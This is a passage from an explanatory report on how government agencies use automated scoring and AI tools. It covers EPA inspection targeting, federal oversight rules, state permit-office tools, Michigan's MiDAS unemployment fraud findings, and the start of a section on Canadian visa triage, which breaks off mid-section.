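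EPA's inspector general reviewed inspections of large generators between 2020 and 2024. Borst (2026) reported in *Watchdog* that federal and state inspectors visited 5,499 of 6,827 sites, about 20% short of their quota, and found violations at 4,661, or 85% of the sites they visited. Many of these violations may have been minor, and the model is supposed to find the severe ones, but a generator that is inspected will probably end up with a violation on its record.

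Two factories with the same badly labeled drums can end up with different compliance histories because of their risk scores, even if the inspector records only real violations. The factory with the high score is inspected, cited and perhaps penalized, while the one with the low score may be among the 1,328 sites that had no inspection in five years. If the cited factory also holds a hazardous-waste permit in California, a serious violation stays in its average for ten years. The citation can also become training data and raise the factory's next risk score.

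An inspection therefore only partly corrects a false prediction. Even if the inspector finds no severe violation, which proves the model wrong about that site, they may still cite the owner for the drums.

A citation rests on what the inspector saw, so it can be sound without mentioning the score. Bergeson & Campbell ask how EPA will document the effect of a model's output on inspection priorities in its administrative records, and what chance companies will have to understand and reproduce it. A company that suspects unfair targeting, or an auditor who wants to know why inspectors never go to a certain county, would need the score on the day the facility was chosen, the list of other facilities considered, and the name of the official who approved the visit.

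### The federal test for high-impact AI

The "principal basis" test for high-impact AI comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The test applies only to decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety," as quoted in National Law Review. The Biden administration's guidance had already used the phrase "principal basis" to define "rights-impacting" AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

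Whether the inspection model meets the test depends on which decision is considered. If EPA fines a company for leaking drums, the leak is the principal basis for the fine. But the score may well be the principal basis for sending the inspector, and an inspection is an official action with material effects on the company. The score also affects safety, because a score that is too low can leave a leaking site uninspected and its neighbors exposed.

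EPA's high-impact label is therefore reasonable, though the agency could have avoided it by saying that the score only informs staff, who choose the sites themselves. EPA made a similar argument for a tool that summarizes public comments and drafts replies, which it does not class as high-impact because the output is not the principal basis for a decision.

Other agencies have used that latitude. They had until April 3, 2026 to make high-impact uses meet the memo's minimum practices or stop using them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that some agencies removed the high-impact label around that time. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they decided were not high-impact, although the rules presume they are. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer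 scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The inspection model would plainly meet that test.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. The first two columns below draw on a summary by FairNow, which sells AI-compliance software, and on the questions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The last column lists what each practice might require in this case.

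| Minimum practice | What it involves | For the inspection model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Try the system in conditions close to real use and plan for the risks | Publish how the field test worked, including how it counted shared picks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, likely effects, costs, independent review and dates for reassessment | Explain which kinds of sites have few or no past inspections |
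| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for worse performance, security problems and harm to privacy or civil rights | Inspect a random sample every year |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Make clear that the score predicts inspection findings and proves no violation |
| Human oversight | Let people step in, make someone accountable and provide a fail-safe | Have a named official approve the inspection list and record any changes |
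| Remedies or appeals | Give affected people a consistent way to contest the outcome | Let a company correct wrong data about its site |
| Feedback | Consult users and the public | Ask inspectors, generators and people who live nearby |

A company can contest a citation, but it normally has no occasion to contest a ranking it has never seen. Correcting the data is a more realistic remedy than an appeal, especially if the data include an old violation by a previous owner or at another site.

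An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system only after concluding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB's guidance requires the agency to report a waiver within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons.

The guidance also requires agencies to report in their inventories on the safeguards for deployed high-impact uses. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so an agency can say that it has tested a system or set up an appeal process without giving the test results or explaining how to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's data, lists 445 high-impact systems, 2 of them at EPA. Only 16 have an established appeal process, and agencies gave no answer about appeals for 317. A blank does not prove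 that the safeguard is missing, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

Human oversight is especially hard to judge from a form because it depends on what inspectors do with the score. The Chicago researchers have proposed a trial, described in J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, that would give inspectors staged access to scores from a new Clean Air Act model. The researchers would track inspection results and survey and interview the inspectors about their beliefs and strategies. If the trial goes ahead, it could show whether inspectors weigh the scores against what they know or just follow the ranking.

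The memo, M-25-21, was still in effect in early October 2026. EPA's *Super Intelligence Compliance Plan & Strategy*, a web page last updated on October 2, cites it as the source of the agency's duties, although the page now says "super intelligence" where the memo says "artificial intelligence."

### The dispute over EPA's impact assessments

The impact assessment could fill many of the gaps in the inventory, but EPA has refused to release it. The dispute began on March 5, 2026, when Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports environmental staff in government, and the Free Information Group made a much wider request for EPA records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to Mondaq's *PEER Seeks Information On EPA's Use Of AI* (2026), they wanted to know whether the agency was using AI to monitor employees' messages and to help assess the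 safety of chemicals.

EPA found only two kinds of matching records: the public inventory and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools," as PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) quotes the reply. EPA withheld the assessments under the deliberative-process privilege, which protects internal discussion that comes before a decision. The withheld assessments very probably include the one for the inspection model, since it is the only high-impact tool that EPA lists as deployed.

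The two groups announced their appeal on September 15, 2026. FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide an appeal, so an answer would be due around mid-October.

The argument for secrecy is that staff who expect publication might write something bland that protects the agency. An impact assessment is only useful if they feel free to say that the data are poor or that the tool isn't ready. EPA can also point out that the memo requires the assessment before deployment, so it comes before the decision it informs, even if it is titled "final."

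PEER's executive director, Tim Whitehouse, argues that the public pays for these tools and has a right to know how they affect health, safety and rights. The word "final" also supports the groups' case, because the privilege covers discussion before a decision but generally not a document that states a position the agency has adopted. If EPA relied on the assessment as its official reason for using the model, it will have difficulty arguing that the privilege covers the whole document.

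EPA has faced this argument before, from a conservative group. In 2022 the agency withheld a final report required by an executive order on equity, citing the same privilege and foreseeable harm from disclosure. America First Legal (2022) appealed, arguing that the privilege did not cover the report.

Companies might game the score, which is a better argument for keeping parts of the assessment secret than the one EPA gave. FOIA has a separate exemption for law-enforcement techniques, and EPA could use it to redact the most revealing variables if disclosing them would help companies evade the law.

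Neither argument justifies withholding every page. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts they can reasonably separate from protected material, and the deliberative-process privilege generally does not cover facts. The model's purpose, the years of data behind it, its error rates and its next review date are mostly facts. A reviewer's advice on whether to deploy the model is much closer to what the privilege protects. EPA could release the facts and withhold the advice. If it rejects the appeal outright, the groups can ask a federal court to order the release.

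## AI tools in environmental permit offices since 2025

EPA uses its model to choose sites to inspect. Since 2025, agencies have also used AI in permit offices to work on applications. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection*, a report for the Environmental Council of the States, Henderson (2026) found at least 36 states whose environmental agencies were using AI or preparing for it, although the council did not formally survey its members.

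Most of the permitting tools check applications, draft permits or answer questions. Few produce anything like a risk score, though North Carolina uses AI to identify high-risk locations from reports about biosolids (treated sewage sludge). Even a completeness check can harm an applicant, because an application marked incomplete may wait as long as one marked risky.

### Minnesota's unexplained "risk determination"

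The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (MPCA) received $780,000 from the state's Technology Modernization Fund to use AI in permitting. Minnesota IT Services' project page, *Transforming Environmental Permitting Through Artificial Intelligence*, lists three tasks: emissions modeling, public comment analysis and "risk determination." The software will group similar public comments, identify themes and draft replies for staff. The page does not explain what the risk determination computes, what threshold it uses or what happens to an application that scores badly.

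A "risk score" in environmental permitting could measure the health risk from a plant's emissions, which would affect the limits in its permit. It could measure the chance that the applicant will break the rules, which might lead to extra monitoring. Or it could rate an application's complexity or the likelihood of a lawsuit, and so determine who reviews the application and how soon. Nobody can judge whether the score is advisory without knowing which of these it measures.

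MPCA's funding application probably explains what the agency means by risk. According to *Build the Infrastructure Before You Deploy*, a blog post from the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, a policy group, MPCA had to explain before it got the money how it would oversee the tool, who would be accountable for its outputs and what would happen when it was wrong. The post doesn't quote or link to the application. Minnesota IT Services' *The engine of modernization* (2026) says a steering team judges proposals to the fund on business value, feasibility, the effect on stakeholders and confidence in delivery. The fund encourages responsible use of AI, but these criteria don't include the questions in the blog post. A permit applicant who wants to know what MPCA means by risk should therefore ask for the funding application.

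The project is a response to long delays. *Streamlining Minnesota's environmental permitting process* (2026), from the Minnesota Chamber Foundation, the research arm of a business association, covers complex permits that a company needs before it can build. It gives a median wait of 352 days and an average of 586 days for 2018 to 2023. The median fell to 268 days in 2025, but only 5 of that year's 38 permits met the agency's 150-day goal. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center puts the median for a complex air permit at nearly 600 days, probably because it mistook the average for the median.

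Many applications spend most of that time waiting for someone to open them. In February 2026, 265 of the 382 pending air permit applications had no staff member assigned, and those 265 had been in the system for a median of 1,419 days. Faster emissions modeling helps an applicant only once a permit writer has the file, although it may free permit writers to take on more files. A risk determination could matter far more if MPCA used it to order the queue, because an applicant near the back could wait for years without ever receiving a refusal they could appeal.

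In *Protecting Minnesota's Environment and Health and Supporting Economic Opportunity through Permitting Reform*, Governor Walz (2026) ordered the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (MPCA), which manages more than 28,000 permits, to pilot AI to improve permitting timelines. The order names no tool and sets no safeguards for the pilot. It required the agency to report on its progress by October 1, 2026.

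A second report is due on December 1. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center describes it as a joint report, but the order assigns it to the state's employment department. The report must cover businesses' concerns, other states' efforts and ways to shorten waits, so it may discuss AI without explaining MPCA's risk determination. The law firm Fredrikson thinks much of the order restates existing duties with minimal accountability.

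### What each output can set off

The table compares six tools that Henderson describes. Several are still in development, and the last column gives plausible consequences rather than reported ones.

| Tool | Output | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, completeness check | Pass, partial or fail, with suggested corrections | The applicant delays filing, or staff send the application back |
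| South Carolina, Permit Pro | A draft renewal of a minor wastewater permit | An outdated or overly strict limit ends up in the final permit |
| Virginia, water permit review | Findings on completeness and on technical questions | Staff demand more evidence or lean toward refusal |
| Tennessee, wetland screening | A map of likely wetlands | A landowner pays for a survey or abandons a project |
| Mississippi, planned wetland tool | An estimate of where wetlands lie | An applicant relies on the estimate without a full field check by the agency |
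| New York, exam monitoring | A flag for suspected cheating | A candidate loses a pesticide-certification exam result |

South Carolina has published the most detail about time savings. Its Department of Environmental Services says Permit Pro cuts drafting from about 100 hours to 15 minutes. The department's test results show smaller savings. Staff time fell from 50–75 hours to 4.5 for finding the right pollution limits, from 15–35 hours to 2.5 for drafting, and from 2.5 hours to 30 minutes for reviewing the application. Total time for the three tasks fell from at least 67.5 hours to 7.5. The 15-minute figure may cover only the time the software takes to produce a draft.

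These figures don't measure how often the drafts are wrong. Permit Pro draws on a facility's historical limits, so a mistake in the old permit can carry over into the new one. If the mistake makes a limit too strict, the facility suffers an adverse action that no official chose. Permit Pro keeps an audit trail, which should let a supervisor compare drafts with final permits. If staff almost never change the drafts, the supervisor should check whether they are reading them.

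Virginia's tool goes further into the substance of an application. In tests on past applications, it assessed whether the applicant had shown sufficient purpose and need for the project. This assessment requires judgment, and an official who adopts a negative answer is close to refusing the permit. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality reports that the pilot beat a typical benchmark of 70% success. Depending on what counts as success, a tool could beat that benchmark and still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The department plans to let applicants use the tool for a fee, which would at least let them see any negative findings before they file.

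Tennessee's wetland map has a more limited role. The state built its model from 75,500 acres of known wetlands and strongly recommends that a qualified professional verify the results. A landowner pays for an unneeded survey if the map shows a wetland that isn't there, but missing a real wetland could be worse, because a builder who trusts the map may fill the wetland without a permit and face a penalty. Mississippi hopes its tool will save applicants from waiting for agency staff to fully map a wetland in the field, but skipping that mapping would also remove a chance to catch the tool's mistakes.

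In New York, facial-recognition software monitors people taking an online pesticide exam and flags eye and face movements that might indicate cheating. A flag is close to an accusation against a named person, yet someone who looks away to think, or who has an eye condition, could trigger one. In describing the system, Henderson does not say who decides whether to invalidate a result. A fair decision would require an official to watch the recording and write down what the candidate appeared to do.

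### When "incomplete" works like a refusal

A completeness check can have serious legal effects, even though it mostly involves confirming that the applicant has attached the right documents. For example, a factory can lose the federal protection that lets it operate while it waits for an air permit.

A finding that an application is incomplete can also delay the start of the review period. Fredrikson explains that Minnesota's nonbinding goals of 90 days for simpler permits and 150 days for complex ones run from the submission of a complete application. The state's natural resources department counts the same way, and Minnesota DNR (2025) reported meeting the 150-day goal for 93.6% of its complex permits. A long dispute over completeness can therefore keep an applicant waiting without affecting the agency's record of meeting its goals.

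The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (MPCA) changed its permitting procedure in 2025. According to its *Improving our permitting processes*, the agency now has 30 business days to tell an applicant about any deficiencies. The applicant then has five business days to fix them before MPCA rules on completeness. According to Fredrikson, the legislature also narrowed MPCA's power to reject applications as incomplete.

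Five days is enough to correct a wrong flag if the applicant knows what caused it. If software overlooks an emissions table because it is in an appendix, the applicant can give the page number. But a vague notice that "emissions data are insufficient" might lead the applicant to arrange an unnecessary new test that no laboratory could finish in a week.

Findings of incompleteness may also affect the consultants who prepare applications. The governor's order requires MPCA to publish an annual list of consultants whose applications were complete at least 80% of the time. If a consultant had eight complete applications out of ten, a single wrong finding of incompleteness would lower the rate from 80% to 70% and keep the consultant off the list.

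Henderson warns that even a small error rate can produce many mistakes, since a tool that gets 2% of 500,000 records wrong makes 10,000 errors. A permit office handles far fewer records, but the same error rate can still make its flags unreliable. *Environmental Permitting* (2024), from the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (MPCA), reported 2,580 applications in one review period, of which the agency returned 2%, or about 52, as incomplete. MPCA's AI project does not list completeness checks among its tasks, but if an office automated them with a tool that had a 2% error rate, the tool would make about as many errors as there were incomplete applications.

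Suppose only the 52 returned applications were incomplete, and a tool misjudged 2% of the incomplete applications and 2% of the complete ones. It would correctly flag about 51 incomplete applications and wrongly flag about 51 of the 2,528 complete ones, so half of its flags would be wrong despite its 98% accuracy. In practice, applicants probably fix other incomplete applications after submitting them, so the share of wrong flags would be lower. An office should still measure that share, because overall accuracy doesn't show it.

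South Carolina's design will let applicants submit their applications even if the tool returns "partial" or "fail," which is a useful safeguard. They will also get feedback immediately instead of learning about a missing attachment weeks later. But a flagged result could still become decisive if staff copy it into a deficiency letter. An office could prevent this by stopping the review clock only when an official signs a finding that names the missing item and the rule that requires it.

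### England's guidance assistant

England's Environment Agency has taken a more cautious approach and published far more about it. Its public record of an AI pilot, *Regulatory Guidance Assistant* (September 2026), describes a search tool for officers who handle permits for small sewage discharges. An officer types a question, and the tool returns excerpts from official guidance with references to the source documents. It is not meant to produce decisions, recommendations, classifications or scores.

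The agency identifies the model (GPT-4.1), the contractor and the role of the official responsible for the tool. It expects about 150 staff users and reports zero automated decisions a month. It explains why it rejected alternatives such as keyword search, decision trees and a larger team of experts. Applicants who disagree with a permit decision must use the normal appeals process. Minnesota's page on its AI project contains almost none of this information, although a risk determination could affect applicants more directly than a search tool could.

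A search tool can still influence a permit, because an officer may impose the wrong condition if the tool finds an outdated rule or misses an exception. The agency tries to prevent this by refreshing the documents every morning and requiring citations in the answers, but its account of human review seems inconsistent. In one place it says that an officer reviews every output and that this review is mandatory. In its list of risks, it says that a search tool "does not require reviewer validation for high-impact outputs." Both statements could be true if the officer who asks the question is the only reviewer, but the agency should state whether that is the case.

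The agency normally keeps conversation transcripts for about 30 days, partly to protect privacy, so an applicant who appeals two months after a refusal might be unable to find out what guidance the tool showed the officer. The software also switches to new versions of the model automatically, so asking the same question later may produce a different answer. Administrators can extend the retention period, or they could save only the relevant transcripts in each permit's case file.

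### Federal tools and the "human in the loop"

Many federal permits need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. In June 2026, the federal council that coordinates permitting for large projects announced funding for AI tools at three agencies (Bloomberg Government, *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*, 2026).

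The Army Corps of Engineers will spend $7.1 million on a system to manage environmental reviews and automate routine steps. The Corps hopes to save more than 42,000 staff hours a year. The Coast Guard will spend $4.8 million on an online system for bridge permits, which will use AI to scan documents into the administrative record. That should reduce copying errors, but if the software misfiles or misreads a document, a court could later review an inaccurate record.

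The third tool could have the largest effect on applicants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which supports broadband projects, will spend part of $2.8 million on a tool to help staff decide whether a project needs an environmental assessment or a longer, much more detailed environmental impact statement. If the tool wrongly points to the longer study, the applicant faces extra delay and cost even if the permit is not refused, while an error in the other direction gives people who live near the project less analysis of possible harm.

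The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which is separate from Minnesota's fund of the same name, called for further permitting projects in July, according to Global Government Forum's *US Technology Modernization Fund seeks proposals on accelerating permitting technology* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *PNNL PermitAI Releases 2 Environmental Review Data Tools* describes a federal laboratory's toolkit that pulls live data from more than 20 government sources. Live data are useful to a reviewer, but they may change after the decision, which can make it harder for a court to review. An office that relies on them needs to save a copy of what the official saw on the day of the decision.

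Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has issued an order that covers AI in permitting, among other uses. According to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the order requires staff to keep "oversight and accountability" and a "human-in-the-loop." The phrase "human-in-the-loop" covers both an official who checks an AI summary against the original study and one who reads only the summary.

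### Five governance steps and a claim about lawsuits

The Environmental Policy Innovation Center proposes a more specific set of safeguards. Its advice is that an agency should:

1. Write down before deployment which decisions AI will inform and which it will not, have lawyers review the document and have a named official sign it. The rules should cover what happens after a flag, such as who reviews an application that the tool marks incomplete.
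2. Name an accountable official for every decision that AI informs. That person must review the output, apply professional judgment and be able to explain the result.
3. Test one use from start to finish on a real project before expanding it, compare the results with what staff would have reached without the tool, and document its errors.
4. Keep logs of what the tool recommended, what the reviewer decided and when, and preserve them after the project ends.
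5. Tell the public where in the process it uses AI and what oversight applies.

These steps are sensible, and an office can apply them to simple tools as well as risk scores. The first step would have required MPCA to define its risk determination. The fourth would require the Environment Agency to keep some transcripts for much longer than 30 days. The White House memo M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so state offices would have to adopt the steps by choice or under state law.

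The fifth step is weaker than it looks because the center suggests that a one-paragraph note in the administrative record is enough. An applicant who finds the note after a refusal has already lost the best chance to correct any mistake the tool made. The office should disclose a flag while the applicant can still respond, and explain which facts led to it.

The center also claims that agencies that are open about their use of AI tend to face fewer legal challenges, but it names no agency and cites no study or count of lawsuits. Beveridge & Diamond warns that opponents of a project may exploit concerns about AI in court, but it still advises agencies to document their use of AI well so that the record can survive judicial review. Emily Domenech, who directs the federal permitting council, told Bloomberg Government that she doesn't fear more litigation, because the tools are not replacing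 the officials who review permits. This is also a prediction, and the tools are too new to provide much evidence for or against it.

The California and EPA cases offer some evidence on whether disclosure leads to more challenges, but they don't settle the question. Safety-Kleen sued over scores that California had disclosed to it, and lost. EPA's refusal to release its impact assessments led to an administrative appeal. Disclosure may make a particular score easier to challenge, but secrecy may provoke disputes about access, so disclosure could increase or reduce the total number of challenges.

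A proper test of whether disclosing AI use affects legal challenges would compare similar permit offices that do and do not disclose it, counting the challenges per thousand decisions and recording who won. It would also have to account for what the tools do, since an office may readily disclose a search assistant but say little about a risk score. A low number of lawsuits could mean that the decisions are sound, or that applicants never learned there was an AI output to challenge.

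## Michigan's automated fraud findings for unemployment benefits

An older, simpler system in Michigan has a measured error rate, which most AI tools in permit offices are too new to have. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud among people who had claimed benefits. Until August 2015, MiDAS could impose a penalty over a data mismatch without anyone reading the file. When the agency later checked those fraud findings, it reversed most of them.

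MiDAS followed "logic trees," fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded; it did not compute a risk score. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and explained how it worked.

### From a mismatch to garnished wages

MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and flagged discrepancies. Many false flags came from a practice called income spreading. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so the agency averaged them and assumed the claimant had earned the same amount every week.

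Suppose a worker earns $9,100 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other six weeks. Averaging those earnings over the quarter gives $700 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden six weeks of wages. The agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the Cahoo plaintiffs, listed wages of $733.45 for each of 13 weeks.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2019) reproduces the eight possible answers to the second question, which include "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason." Apart from "Other," no option let claimants say that their reports had been correct.

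Claimants who had chosen electronic mail had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If a claimant did not reply, the logic trees required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also denied intending to mislead it. MiDAS had no way to judge intent. It usually made its findings at night.

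The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. It billed Patti Jo Cahoo $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The worker in the invented example, who received $362 a week, would owe $2,172 for the six weeks of benefits and a penalty of $8,688.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and, if the claimant did not pay, arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to hand over the claimant's refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages. It collected $5,983.71 from the refunds and wages of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk.

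### The agency's review of its own findings

The agency released its first results in December 2016, after federal officials raised concerns. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact counts. The Sixth Circuit's opinion gives the same 93% rate for "over 22,000" findings but attributes the review to the state's Auditor General. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) later gave interim figures for cases with some staff involvement. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

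| Fraud findings | Stage of review | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only | First results, December 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement | Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Computer only | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, based on the final percentages. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the final 40,195 computer-only cases, the reversal rate for the rest was about 74%. The 93% figure is therefore correct for the first batch but too high for all the computer's findings.

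The 44% figure applies to 22,589 cases. Early reports, such as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), gave a total of 53,633 fraud findings. Subtracting the first batch leaves about 31,000, which is more than investigators handled because it also includes computer-only findings that the agency had not yet reviewed.

A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the case fraud. According to the Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They may still have had to repay the benefits, but they did not owe the penalty.

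The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals, which probably included many wrong findings too. A February 2016 state audit, summarized in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed.

### Why adding a person was not enough

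Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones. This doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, because the cases that reached them may have been different. Even so, an office that is wrong in 44% of its fraud findings should not impose fourfold penalties.

The main reason is that employees applied the same logic trees as the software. If a claimant hadn't answered the questionnaire, the rules required a fraud finding. Employees also relied on the same wage figures, and an investigator who accepted an averaged wage as fact would repeat the software's mistake. In the interim results for cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the findings it reversed.

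An employee's name in a case file proves little about how carefully the agency handled the case. MiDAS logged each change in a case's status with either an employee's name or the word "batch," which meant the software had made the change. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries. Yet after the post office returned a notice as undeliverable, nobody sent her the questionnaire again, even when she gave the agency a new address. The agency issued another fraud finding two weeks later, and she won a late appeal in 2017.

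The agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings in Mendyk's file, but the log shows that "batch" closed the cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without that log, the court would have had only the agency's account.

FAST and CSG Government Solutions, a consultant on the project, argued that human examiners had decided the cases of at least four of the five plaintiffs, so automation had not injured those plaintiffs. The district court answered that the logic trees dictated the result whether an employee or MiDAS applied them.

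CSG had advised a different design, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. CSG's design would have been safer than the one the agency chose, but agreeing with the computer would still have been easier than disagreeing.

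### Silence, notice and the order of events

The most serious design fault was treating a claimant's failure to reply as proof of fraud. Not replying is strong evidence of fraud only if guilty people do it much more often than innocent ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants have lied, and that 60% of those who lied and 50% of the others don't reply. That leaves 60 guilty and 450 innocent people who didn't reply. Their chance of having committed fraud is about 12%, up from 10% for all flagged claimants, but a rule that treats no reply as fraud would penalize all 510.

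Innocent claimants had good reasons not to reply. According to the complaint, MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it posted questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Later evidence showed that the agency had sent email alerts to people who chose them and paper letters to others, although the complaint had alleged that it sent neither. Cahoo admitted to sometimes deleting the agency's emails, but she had stopped receiving benefits almost a year before the questionnaire arrived, and she said that the generic alert did not look important. An agency that accuses a former claimant of fraud should at least confirm that the person has received the accusation.

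The questionnaire gave no facts about the suspected fraud, although the agency's earlier forms had, so claimants who did open it could not tell what they had to explain. CSG had recommended that the form state the possible overpayment and penalty, but the agency left this out, along with any warning that not responding would lead to a fraud finding. The later notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid but not for thinking the claimant had lied.

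The agency also acted on findings before anyone had to examine them. The first guaranteed human review was an appeal, and the 30 days to file one could run out before the claimant knew about the case. The notices didn't mention that claimants could appeal late for good cause. Hyon Pak said he learned of the findings against him when the agency took his federal tax refund, although someone had opened his online account on the day the agency issued the findings.

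A permit office could make the same mistakes with an automated deficiency notice. Suppose its software reports a gap in a factory's emissions data, emails a consultant who has left the project, and refuses the application when the deadline passes. The application would be refused because nobody answered an email, even though the data might have been complete. An official should confirm that the notice reached the applicant and that data is missing before the office refuses an application.

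### What the courts decided

In the first major settlement, in the federal case Zynda v. Arwood, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings from that period. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement as codifying practices the agency had adopted after switching off automatic findings.

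In Cahoo, five claimants sought damages from agency officials and contractors. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit rejected that defense for the due-process claim, holding that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state ended their benefits or seized their tax refunds. It dismissed the claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure. The court was ruling on allegations, so the plaintiffs still had to prove their case.

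In a later ruling on whether the case needed a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the agency's forms did not adequately tell claimants that it was accusing them of fraud. The court left open how far this had harmed four of the plaintiffs and dismissed Pak's claim because he had suffered no constitutional injury. In 2023, a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticized the system but decided that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

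Claimants had more success suing the state itself. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the plaintiffs relied on the due-process clause of Michigan's constitution, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* quotes two exceptions: people cannot sue for damages when the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or when another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The ruling did not set an amount of compensation.

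By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. Bridge Michigan reports that the state made another payment in fall 2022, after the Bauserman ruling.

### New rules and a new system

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after employees warned its director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. In September, the US Department of Labor told her that federal rules required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations before any fraud finding, and that an automated system could not make the finding. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation that November.

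Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. This rules out the original process, but because of the word "solely", an employee could still glance at the discrepancy and approve the finding. The law would protect claimants better if it also required the employee to record evidence of intent. Further changes took effect in July 2026, including a revised appeals process and more chances to apply for hardship waivers, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment law changes in effect*.

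An agency can also withhold money without finding fraud. For an honest claimant, an investigation that never ends has much the same effect as a refusal. A state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential found that, as of December 2022, Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted benefit programs during the pandemic.

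In 2022 the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS for more than $78 million over 10 years. It hoped to launch the system by 2025, according to WKAR's *UIA names Deloitte to replace current unemployment system* (2022). The replacement, MiUI, fully launched on November 9, 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that MiUI automates standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. Workers can no longer file new claims or certify for benefits by phone, which makes reliable online notices even more important.

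The launch involved a week of downtime and a switch from biweekly to weekly certification, so some workers could receive notices wrongly stating that they were late. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency urged these workers to answer any questionnaire promptly and promised to review each situation individually. It expected to find that most had been on time or had good cause for the delay. The individual review will matter most to workers who never see the questionnaire, provided that it happens before the agency stops their benefits.

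## Visa and permit triage in Canada and the United Kingdom

Unlike Michigan, which let software accuse people of fraud, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) allows only an officer to refuse an application. Its software may make findings only in the applicant's favor. This rule covers visitor visas and several kinds of work permit. It prevents automatic refusals, but it gives less protection to applicants whose files the software does not select for faster processing.

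Visitor visa applicants must be both eligible and admissible. They are eligible if they meet the program's requirements, and admissible if security and criminal checks give no reason to keep them out. For these visas, the software can determine only eligibility.

### How the software sorts applications

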